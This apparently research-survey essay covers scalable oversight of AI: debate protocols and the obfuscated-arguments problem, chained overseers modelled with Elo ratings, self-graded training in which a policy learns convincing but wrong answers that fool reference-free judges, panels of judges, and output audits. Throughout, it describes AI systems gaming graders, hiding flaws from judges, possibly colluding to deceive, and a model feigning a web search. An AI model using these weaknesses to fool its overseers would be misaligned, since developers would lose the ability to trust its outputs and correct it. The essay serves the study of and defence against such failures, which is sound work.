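A critic's objection helps only if the labeller can tell whether it is right. Suppose the critic says the answer about the farm misreads the narrator, the policy denies it, and the labeller hasn't read enough of the novel to know which to believe. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that the two sides keep arguing until they reach a point the labeller can check.

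### How a debate narrows a question

In the basic version, which *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* traces back to the 2018 paper, two AI systems, often copies of the same model, argue for different answers to a question. They take turns making statements and attacking each other's. A human judge then picks one of the two answers, and training rewards the debater who argued for it and penalises the other. Each debater therefore gains by exposing the other's mistakes, whereas a policy that criticises its own work may lose by exposing its mistakes.

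The proposal depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gives the example of Robert Moses, a New York official who drafted bills containing clauses that gave him more power. Legislators noticed the clauses only after passing the bills. An opponent as skilled as Moses would have pointed them out before the vote, and the legislators could have confirmed them by reading a few lines.

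A dispute about the novel shows how this can work when the judge has almost no time. The honest debater says that the word "farm" appears 412 times in the book's 900 pages, and the liar says 430. The honest debater asks the liar for separate counts for each half of the book. These must add up to 430, so at least one is wrong, and the honest debater, who knows the true counts, challenges a wrong one. The liar then has to split that half in the same way. After at most ten splits, the dispute concerns a single page, and the judge can settle it by counting the uses of "farm" on that page.

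Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved a general result of this kind. If a single AI system supplies solutions, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is larger than NP. A typical example is deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game. Nobody can search every possible game, but if two perfect players play one, the judge only has to see who wins.

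"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was a neural network that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. The judge was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were random and 88.9% accurate when two debaters chose them.

A human judge might simply prefer the more eloquent debater. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* acknowledges this worry and responds that the other debater has to point out any manipulation. That works only if the other debater can explain what is wrong. The PSPACE theorem assumes this ability because it assumes perfect play.

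### When neither debater can find the flaw

Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, tested debate with human debaters and judges. Irving recalls in the 80,000 Hours interview that the debaters argued about physics problems before a judge who didn't know the answers. Barnes found and fixed several weaknesses in the rules before reaching one she couldn't fix. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that sounded right but contained a mistake somewhere. The honest debater suspected a mistake but couldn't find it. The dishonest debater didn't know where it was either, and could say that an opponent who knew of a flaw would point to it.

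This is the obfuscated-arguments problem. The factoring example with two 1,000-digit primes shows why it can be so severe. Alice claims that the product of the primes is itself prime, meaning that no number from 2 up to its square root divides it. Bob knows this is false, because a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice splits the possible divisors into two ranges and claims that neither contains a divisor. One of these claims is false, but Bob has to guess which. Alice then splits the range he picks in the same way, and Bob would have to guess correctly more than 3,300 times in a row to reach the divisor. After his first wrong guess, the debate is about a range where everything Alice says is true. The judge eventually tests a single number, finds that it doesn't divide the product, and declares Alice the winner.

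Bob knows that Alice is wrong somewhere, but he doesn't know where, unlike the honest debater in the dispute about the word "farm", who knew which half of the book to challenge. In this case Bob could explain his test to the judge, but experts often have good reason to doubt an argument without having such a test.

The judge can't avoid the problem by siding with whoever claims that a long argument has a hidden flaw, because liars could then defeat every correct one by making that claim. She could reject all long arguments, but she would then lose the answers that only a long argument can support, including answers to some of the questions she needs help with.

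Irving thinks any method in which AI systems help people supervise stronger systems, not just debate, could run into this problem once people can no longer supervise reliably. His reason is that a system may be better at finding evidence for a false claim than at finding evidence against it.

### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, makes the honest side's job easier. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate moves to that claim, which she breaks down in turn, and continues until it reaches a claim the judge can check.

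Suppose Alice splits the possible divisors into 1,000 ranges and claims that none contains a divisor. Bob knows that one does, but doesn't know which, so he gives each claim a probability of 99.9%. If the judge treats the claims as independent, the chance that all 1,000 are true is only 37%, so Alice hasn't established her conclusion. To do so, she would have to show that some of Bob's estimates are too low. But she doesn't know where the divisor is either, so she can't justify a probability above 99.9% for any range.

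A dishonest estimator could abuse this rule. If Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 steps and knows that every step is true, Bob can still rate each step at 99.9%. Each error of a tenth of a percentage point is too small for her to prove, but together they again reduce the probability of her conclusion to 37%. With ten steps, it would be 99%.

The paper's guarantee therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion barely changes when the probability of each step changes slightly. In an online comment, Irving also lists a condition called A-provability, which requires Alice to know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest one.

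Some true answers have no stable argument, so the judge can't accept them. Leike's hypothetical system that correctly guesses which numbers are prime, but can give no evidence, would lose such a debate. This limitation is acceptable if developers can manage without these answers. The theorem applies only to questions with stable arguments, and nobody knows how many important questions about a superhuman system's work have them. Irving, who helped design the protocol, says in the interview that there is still no good solution to obfuscated arguments. He adds that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system, that any current method of scalable oversight would work.

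### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer and the judge decides whether to believe it. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes an early test in which researchers hired half of New York University's debate team as debaters. The judges had not read the story being debated, but the debaters could show them verified quotations from it. Judges were more accurate after debates than after consultancy, and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

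Results with AI debaters have been mixed. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that judges who couldn't see the story became more accurate as the debaters became better at winning. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found little or no gain over consultancy when the judge could see the same information as the debaters. Some of the benefit in the story experiments may therefore have come from the quotations, which gave judges text they couldn't otherwise see.

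Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied the harder case, where the judge can see the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program could check. A stronger model proposed a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model acted as critic and could agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy runs had no critic, and the proposer argued only for its own answer, which made consultancy a stronger baseline than in some earlier experiments.

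The main measure was macro-F1, which averages a score for recognising right answers with a score for recognising wrong ones, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. If 70% of answers are right, such a judge is correct 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of 41%.

| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge did its own checking (consultancy → debate) |
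|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

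The lower figure for the first pair comes from simpler instructions, under which consultancy did better. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem instead of summarising what it had heard.

Where debate helped, it cut the judge's false positive rate by 7 to 10 points, while the judge rejected right answers roughly as often as before. False positives matter most here because training amplifies them. Consultancy made judges more likely to agree with the proposer, whether or not the proposer was right. On the code problems, adding a second consultant did not close the gap with debate, so debate's benefit there did not come simply from using more compute.

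Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that both held in the three successful pairs and both failed in the other two. The critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. When gpt-oss-20B was given a critique, it mostly stopped doing its own checking.

A wide generation–verification gap didn't predict whether debate would succeed. In every pair, including those where debate failed, the stronger model scored higher when it checked answers (76% to 91%) than when it solved the problems itself (60% to 74%). These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a checker that approved every answer would be right as often as the model solved the problem. Still, the finding counts against the argument that easy checking makes oversight easy. Debate's value to a judge depends on whether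 the critic can check answers better than the judge can.

Five pairs are too few to make the two conditions more than a plausible hypothesis. The conditions always held or failed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one matters more. The successful pairs were also the most capable ones. A developer could still measure both conditions before relying on debate, which would take far fewer resources than discovering the problem after training.

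### One critique did most of the work

Elasky and colleagues also removed the rebuttals, so that the judge saw only the proposed solution and the critic's first response. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict as after a full debate 94% to 99% of the time. A single critique, the kind of help that human evaluators got from CriticGPT, therefore produced nearly all of the benefit of a full debate in a shorter exchange.

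In those pairs, the judges' scores were also within three points of the critic's own score. A developer could have used the critic's verdicts as the labels, without a judge, and done about as well. Recchia and colleagues found the same difficulty with human evaluators. The judge could still protect against a critic that misleads people to gain reward, but this experiment didn't test that because its critics had no such incentive.

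The experiment is also a limited test of the theory because rebuttals didn't help. In theory, a judge can settle questions far beyond her own ability because a long exchange narrows the dispute step by step. Irving says that current models can't sustain such an exchange, because their accuracy decays after a couple of turns, while people can debate for hours and trade hundreds of points. In his comment on prover–estimator debate, he also says that most experiments since the original paper have been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments. The good results from one round of criticism are no evidence that this problem has been solved, because a debate that ends after the first objection gives a liar little opportunity to build a 1,000-step argument.

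Elasky and colleagues also did not train a policy on the improved labels. *Empirical Progress on Debate* points out that the field has mostly measured whether judges become more accurate, although the aim is to train truthful models. It predicts that training such models would take as much investment as companies have put into RLHF. Better labels should help, but training would also select for arguments that still fool the judge.

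### Letting each model oversee the next

A judge of fixed ability becomes less useful as the policy improves. Irving compares this to training a Go program only to beat one weak opponent. The program learns tricks that work on that opponent, then loses badly to strong players. One possible solution is to improve the overseer too. People could oversee a model slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to oversee a slightly better one, and so on until they reach a system they could never have supervised directly.

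The weakness of such a chain is that every link has to hold. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, put numbers on this by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to defeat it. They rated the players on the Elo scale from chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and its opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

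p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal players each win half the time, and a player who is 400 points behind wins 9.1% of the time.

Each model has a general rating for overall ability and a separate rating for each role in the game, which allows for games that favour one side. If catching misbehaviour is easier than hiding it, an overseer could have a higher rating in the game than its opponent despite a much lower general rating. The slope is the number of points a model's game rating rises for each point of general rating.

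Engels and colleagues divide the general gap into n equal steps and multiply the overseer's chances of winning at each:

chance for the whole chain = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

With a general gap of 400 points and a slope of 1 for both roles, the formula gives the opponent a lead of D − 400 + 400/n at every step. Here D is the final system's lead over the first overseer in the game itself, which is negative if the overseer is ahead.

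| Steps | Each step if D = 400 | Whole chain if D = 400 | Each step if D = −200 | Whole chain if D = −200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 76.0% | 76% |
| 2 | 24.0% | 5.8% | 90.9% | 83% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 1.7% | 94.7% | 80% |
| 8 | 42.9% | 0.1% | 96.0% | 72% |

With D = 400, neither side has an advantage when the players are equally capable. Shorter steps make each contest more even, but the overseer still loses more than half of them, so a longer chain only adds chances to fail. If the overseer starts 200 points ahead, dividing the gap into two steps helps because the gain at each step outweighs the added risk of another step. With more than two steps, the added risk outweighs the gain.

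For this gap and these slopes, two steps beat one only if an overseer would catch an equally capable opponent at least 73% of the time. A chain can therefore only extend an advantage that overseers already have. Developers would first have to show that checking is considerably easier than deceiving for the work in question, and show it again at each new level of ability.

Engels and colleagues also estimated the ratings from games between real language models. At a 400-point general gap, and with the best number of steps, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the three other games. Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but only slightly above the 50% that a judge would get by picking sides at random. A judge who knew the answer to about 3% of the questions and guessed on the rest would do about as well.

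Encouragingly, more capable judges did better on three of the four sets of questions, while more capable debaters did not become better at defeating them. This is less surprising because the judge always hears from two debaters of the same ability. The result also depends on the debaters really opposing each other, and two advanced systems might instead cooperate to deceive the judge.

These rates are rough estimates. The models misbehaved because they were instructed to, the general ratings came from public votes on chatbots, and nobody ran a whole chain. The formula also treats the steps as independent, but real failures could be correlated, for example if every model inherited the same blind spot from its overseer.

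Even a good chain of overseers might not be good enough if developers need to use it repeatedly. Engels and colleagues show how the risk accumulates when any failure means a permanent loss of control. If each use has a 95% chance of success, the chance of 14 uses without a failure is just under half.

Optimists can object that a model can be a good overseer without being perfectly trustworthy. If it is close enough to what its developers intended, it might steer its successor closer still, so that errors shrink with each generation. The formula omits this possibility because it treats each step as either a success or a failure. Irving thinks such self-correction is possible and calls it a "basin of attraction" around good behaviour. He also thinks developers might start outside that basin, or use a training method that doesn't have one, in which case each generation would make the errors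 worse. Developers can't yet measure which of these situations they are in.

### Yudkowsky and Irving

Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), opens with a survey of their disagreements. Yudkowsky said he believes that current human institutions, and any that closely resemble them, are not capable of superalignment, the task of aligning systems far more capable than people. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

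Yudkowsky had earlier argued that people couldn't verify AI systems' contributions to alignment research. If he is right, debate has a basic problem, because someone must decide whether a protocol for overseeing superhuman systems is sound before anyone can rely on its verdicts.

Irving hopes that mathematics can do part of this work in advance. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he describes how Resolution, the research organisation he cofounded, plans to attempt this. Its researchers would write simplified models of superintelligent systems and try to prove that one oversight method fails in them and another succeeds. They would then test the better method in small experiments designed to reproduce the expected failure, and pass it to AI companies to try on their own systems. Irving thinks AI can speed up this research more than most, because a computer can check proofs.

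A proof of this kind covers only the simplified model, and people still have to judge whether that model resembles the real system. Irving accepts that theory wouldn't give full confidence, and wants to combine debate-like methods with research on how an AI's character forms during training and how far it persists.

He is also far from confident about the present situation. He thinks superintelligence is most likely to arrive within two or three years, and that developers should already have slowed down. The two men therefore seem to disagree more about whether anyone could develop adequate methods in time than about whether today's methods are adequate.

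Irving thinks the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't. He suggests that companies might be able to use methods two to ten times slower during a temporary pause, which they would find hard to accept while racing each other. In response to doubts about institutions, he says a slowdown might need the agreement of fewer than ten people, including the heads of the leading AI companies and of a couple of countries.

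## AI judges working without a human check

Companies reluctant to accept slow oversight can let a model grade the outputs without human review, which is much faster. A model can grade far more answers than a company could pay people to read, and it sometimes grades them better than people do. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was right more often than a majority vote of human raters, and in the successful debate experiments the critic's own verdicts were about as accurate as the judge's.

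What such a grade measures depends on the information the judge has. A judge with a reference answer only has to decide whether the proposed answer agrees with the reference. A reference-free judge has only the question and the proposed answer, so unless it works out the solution itself, it can only grade how plausible the answer looks. For the question about the farm, a judge without the novel could tell that an answer is coherent and contains quotations, but not whether the quotations mean what the answer claims.

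Plausible answers are right more often than implausible ones, so the grade still carries some information about R*. But training a policy to raise the grade can destroy most of that information.

### Training a model on its own grades

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each training question and graded them without seeing the correct one. Zhou then trained the model to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected, and repeated the process. This is a form of self-play, because one model is both policy and judge. A separate program compared the final answers with the official ones, but Zhou kept its results out of the training and the judge's prompts.

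On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 21% to 20%. When Zhou extended the training to five rounds, the pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy hardly changed.

The gap between the two figures follows from the judge's two kinds of mistake. Let a be the policy's accuracy, FPR the judge's false positive rate and FNR the share of right answers it rejects. The judge passes a(1 − FNR) right answers and (1 − a)FPR wrong ones, so

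gap = pass rate − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR.

The table applies this to 1,000 answers. The second column uses error rates from the most conservative of the three runs, so its pass rate is slightly below the average of 94%.

| | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 209 | 202 |
| Wrong answers | 791 | 798 |
| Right answers accepted | 201 | 195 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 515 | 723 |
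| Pass rate | 72% | 92% |
| Gap | 0.51 | 0.72 |

The judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers before any training, so most of the final gap was there from the start. Self-play then removed nearly all of the judge's remaining ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Afterwards, the judge accepted 97% of right answers and 91% of wrong ones.

The gap between the judge's pass rate and the policy's true accuracy, a, is largest when the judge accepts everything, where it equals 1 − a. At 20% accuracy, this maximum is 80 percentage points, and the average gap in the experiment was 74. The maximum is only arithmetic, since no pass rate can exceed 100%. But a developer who knows that a policy is right 90% of the time can use it to work out that a judge can overstate the policy's accuracy by at most ten points.

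Zhou also checked whether the answers had changed or the judge had become more lenient. On a sample of 128 questions, the original, untrained judge accepted 65% of the wrong answers from before self-play and 89% of those from after it, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average than before, so the policy hadn't achieved this by padding. They had a tidy structure and faulty arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct final answers instead, with the same training method and data, accuracy rose by three points and the judge's gap barely changed. Wen and colleagues' control experiment with human evaluators had a similar result.

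The pass rate often rises without a gain in accuracy, but not always. With Google's Gemma model as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs while accuracy stayed flat, and didn't rise at all in the other two.

### Why the policy's accuracy matters

Zhou deliberately made the policy bad at school mathematics to imitate a policy working at the edge of its ability. It had to return a short structured answer with its reasoning turned off, which kept its accuracy low on problems it could otherwise mostly solve.

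When the policy could reason, it started at 84% accuracy on a variant of the same problems, and the gap after self-play was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the policy started at 89% and the judge slightly understated its accuracy. Developers who use a model's own grades on problems it usually solves therefore face much less risk than the headline result suggests. The judge was still poor, though. When the policy started at 84%, the judge accepted 54% of the wrong answers after self-play, and the gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept.

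A large gap can also appear when the model's reasoning is left on. Zhou had a smaller Qwen3 model write programs this way, and about 30% of them were correct. The model then graded 16 programs for each problem, and Zhou selected the one it rated highest. Compared with taking a single program, this raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose from 27% to 29%. No training was involved, so a developer who only uses a reference-free judge to pick the best of several answers has the same problem on work that the policy usually gets wrong.

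### Judges that accept the same mistakes

One defence is to use a judge from another company, which might not share the first judge's weaknesses. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter policy's mathematics answers to several judges that had no part in its training.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after self-play |
|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters (the policy's own judge) | 65% → 91% |
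| Qwen3, 14 billion | 57% → 77% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 48% → 57% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 76% → 92% |
| Small Qwen3, Llama and Gemma, all three accepting | 44% → 55% |

The policy trained only on Qwen's grades, but Llama and Gemma also accepted more of its mistakes afterwards. Zhou attributes this to all reference-free judges responding to much the same signs of plausibility.

An example shows why this weakens a unanimity rule. Suppose half of a policy's wrong answers look plausible and half look odd, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the odd ones. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers. If their verdicts were unrelated, all three would accept only 12.5% of wrong answers, but they accept 36.5% because the same answers look plausible to all of them. If training makes 90% of wrong answers look plausible, that figure rises to 66%. When every judge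 is nearly certain to accept an answer, the panel is too, and Zhou proved that other voting rules have the same weakness, provided an extra vote in favour never counts against an answer.

The real judges' errors overlapped only modestly, however. Three judges with the error rates in the table, but with independent errors, would have unanimously accepted 47% of the wrong answers, and the real judges accepted 55%. Most of the failure came from individual judges being far too lenient. On the programming problems, where the judges were stricter, panels of three unanimously accepted only 16% of wrong programs before any optimisation. That was 2.4 times the rate expected from independent verdicts, but lower than the 26% accepted by the strictest member alone.

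This advantage may not last once a policy trains against the panel. When Zhou made unanimous approval the reward on the mathematics problems, the share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy stayed the same. A fourth judge that had no role in the reward accepted 85%, up from 56%. An alarm based on disagreement between judges would miss the wrong answers that they all accept.

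### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also tried telling the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the policy's answer if it was unsure. On the sample of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept the policy's answer only if they matched. The judge could still see the policy's answer throughout, but its false positive rate fell to 1.2%.

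A judge that commits to its own answer before seeing the policy's accepts a wrong answer only if it made the same mistake. Its false positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems. This judge was right 93% of the time when it worked this way, so its false positive rate could be at most 7%. The actual rate was lower because two solvers that are both wrong often give different answers.

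By the same reasoning, a judge that accepts 71.9% of wrong answers can't be solving the problems independently, whatever its instructions. Zhou concludes that seeing an answer first makes the judge more likely to accept it. This is plausible, but the two judges also used different acceptance rules. The commit-first judge required an exact match, whereas the other scored answers from 0 to 1 and accepted those scoring at least 0.5.

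The method also worked as a training reward. Over three runs, a judge that solved the problems without seeing the policy's answers accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The better reward prevented exploitation, but the policy's accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

In these results, the judge was much more capable than the policy it graded. Both were the same model, but only the policy had its reasoning suppressed, so the judge could solve 93% of the problems and the policy about 20%. The programming experiment used weaker judges. Committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, and a judge with 14 billion did no better. For the smallest judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64. If a judge can solve only 30% of the problems, the guarantee allows it to accept up to 70% of wrong answers.

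Commit-first judging also gives up any advantage from the generation–verification gap, because the judge has to solve every problem it checks. When a more capable policy finds a right answer that the judge can't reach, the judge rejects it. Rejecting a right answer is safer than accepting a wrong one, but a policy trained on such verdicts would learn to give the judge's answers, including its wrong ones. The method can make a judge of a given ability much harder to exploit, but it can't extend oversight to problems beyond that ability.

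### Grading research proposals

The remedy also requires answers that match exactly. Two good research proposals may have nothing in common, so a judge can't assess one by writing its own and looking for a match. Zhou leaves open-ended work to future research and suggests that a judge could commit to a list of criteria first. Proposals also have no answer key, so researchers can't directly count the judge's mistakes.

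*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard. Ten AI safety researchers scored 135 proposals, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. AI models then had to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

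The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. All the others scored within the range that guessing could produce (about ten points either side of 50% for a test this small). Other researchers' scores agreed with the chosen labels an estimated 77% of the time. Weak judges matter more if policies are good at exploiting them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly. If so, it needs a much better judge than the models in this test.

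Some of the failures were consistent biases. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to focus on this. Fable was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score implies it was right on only about four of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points.

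Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers, and a bias that developers can identify is easier to fix than a general lack of judgement. Fable also improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer. But until developers fix the bias, a policy trained on such grades would probably learn to write proposals that rephrase the question.

### What the experts' 77% measures

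The 77% figure, like the agreement rate between NeurIPS committees, measures only how well human verdicts agree with one another. The benchmark does not record which research would have turned out better.

Suppose two researchers each pick the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are unrelated. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)².

Agreement of 77% then means that each is right 87% of the time. It could equally mean that each is right 13% of the time, but that is hard to believe of experienced researchers. More realistically, their mistakes may be related. If they all overrate a fashionable technique, they will agree more often without being right more often, and the 77% will overstate how good their judgement is.

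The 92 pairs were also unusually easy to agree on. Across all pairs of proposals written for the same question, researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after it. Agreement reached 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers were strongly confident about after discussion, and rose further when they also kept only large differences in score. A stricter comparison, limited to cases where another researcher had scored both proposals, gives 83% agreement but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

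On a typical pair, then, one expert's preference barely helped predict another's. This may be due more to the proposals than to the experts. One model wrote them all, and they passed through the same filters, so many were probably about equally good. The researchers also worked quickly. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

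More time would resolve only some of the disagreements. In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal and 9% because someone didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about things like how well a technique would work, which an experiment might settle. A further 21% came from how researchers weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success, and some of these disagreements may have no right answer.

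These limits matter for a developer who wants to automate the experts' role. If the experts' labels are right 87% of the time, a judge that always chose the better proposal would score only 87%, losing points only where it was right and the experts were wrong. Even a score of 77% would show only that a model could stand in for R_human.

Low scores on this test don't mean that models lack research judgement in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments and learn from the results on eight AI research tasks, while a separate agent wrote all the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner (2026) found that AI agents beat 28 experienced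 researchers at reducing failures such as deception and sycophancy in other models. They note that they used a benchmark to determine whether each method worked, rather than relying on a fallible person.

Those agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which scored no better than chance on TASTE, so a difference between models can't explain that contrast. The tasks differed in several ways, but in both studies the models could run an experiment, see the score and try again, and nobody had to trust a judge's opinion of an idea. To get the same kind of evidence about two research proposals, someone would have to carry out both.

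## Auditing the outputs that humans can still check

Carrying out every research proposal would cost too much, but a developer could try a few picked at random. Much of the optimistic case for human oversight depends on samples like this. A policy that can write research nobody can judge will also answer many questions that people can judge, such as those about a single chapter or a short program. If the proxy reward has stopped tracking R*, some of those answers will probably be wrong too, and careful evaluators should find them. The company with the 900-page novel can't pay for careful checks of 100,000 answers, but it can probably pay for 300.

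### How an audit works

The company first decides which answers count as checkable, for example those that a reader can judge from one chapter in an hour. It should fix this rule before anyone sees the answers or their scores, so that it can't dismiss an awkward answer as too hard to check. It then draws a random sample of the checkable answers and gives each answer to two readers who don't know the proxy's score. A third reader settles disagreements.

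Finally, the company compares the readers' verdicts with the proxy's scores. It needs the error rate among the highest-scoring answers as well as the overall rate, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest. If 95% of ordinary answers are right but only 70% of the top-scoring tenth are, more training is likely to make the policy worse.

A developer can also audit the highest-scoring sessions. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a reinforcement-learning project, describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 training sessions in 147 environments. For the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, the auditors rebuilt the work that had earned the score and checked what it did. This is a good way to catch cheating, but it can't give an error rate, because these sessions aren't a random sample.

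Looking only at the latest high scores can also hide how a problem began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns human auditors against this after testing an AI auditor on several training runs. When the AI auditor succeeded, it compared outputs from many stages of training and narrowed down when a shortcut first appeared. When it read outputs from only the first and last stages, it could detect a shortcut but not tell when the shortcut had started. Most of these shortcuts left visible traces in the wording or layout, so subtler ones may be harder to find.

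### What 300 clean checks show

Suppose the readers check 300 random answers and find no mistakes. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The company can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. After n checks with no mistakes, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3/n at the same confidence, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 checks.

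This limit applies only to the pool of answers the company sampled from, which here excludes every question that needs more than a chapter. It also covers only mistakes that the readers would notice. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, applies the same formula to drug trials that record no harm, and advises checking how thoroughly each trial looked for harm. If evaluators notice a share s of mistakes, the limit rises to 3/(ns). In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, evaluators accepted 65% of the trained model's wrong answers, so s was 0.35. At that rate, 300 checks that found no mistakes would show only that the error rate is below 2.9%. Planting flaws can help estimate s, though natural flaws may be harder to notice.

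OpenAI has tried auditing on a much larger scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took random ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and searched the replies for misbehaviour. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. It also made some large errors, including one forecast that was 21 times too low.

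They also searched about 700,000 real replies for new kinds of misbehaviour after GPT-5.4's release. They calculated that any kind present in at least 0.00286% of replies would almost certainly appear ten or more times in the sample, and assumed that their automated auditor would spot anything that appeared that often. The evidence for this assumption is thin. The auditor would have caught one fairly common failure, in which a model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The method also can't rule out very rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of one million.

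AI graders supplied the labels both before and after release. If they can't detect some kind of failure, it will be missing from both the forecast and the measured outcome, and the two will still agree. People would have to check a sample of the graders' labels to find such failures.

### The outputs nobody checked

Suppose 80% of a policy's outputs are checkable and 1% of these are wrong. The other 20% could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate lies somewhere between 0.8% and 20.8%. If c is the checkable share and e is the error rate within it, then

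ce ≤ overall error rate ≤ ce + (1 − c).

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) derives the same kind of range for data with missing outcomes. The width of the range equals the missing share, here 20 percentage points, and a bigger sample doesn't reduce it. If the company checks 30,000 answers instead of 300, it will estimate the 1% more precisely but will still know nothing about the other 20% of outputs. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about those outputs.

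| Assumption about the unchecked 20% | Overall error rate | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% to 20.8% | Nothing needed |
| At least as many errors as in the checkable part | 1% to 20.8% | Evidence that these questions are harder |
| One to five times the checkable error rate | 1% to 1.8% | Expensive checks on a random sample of them |
| The same error rate | 1% | Chance alone decided which outputs people checked |

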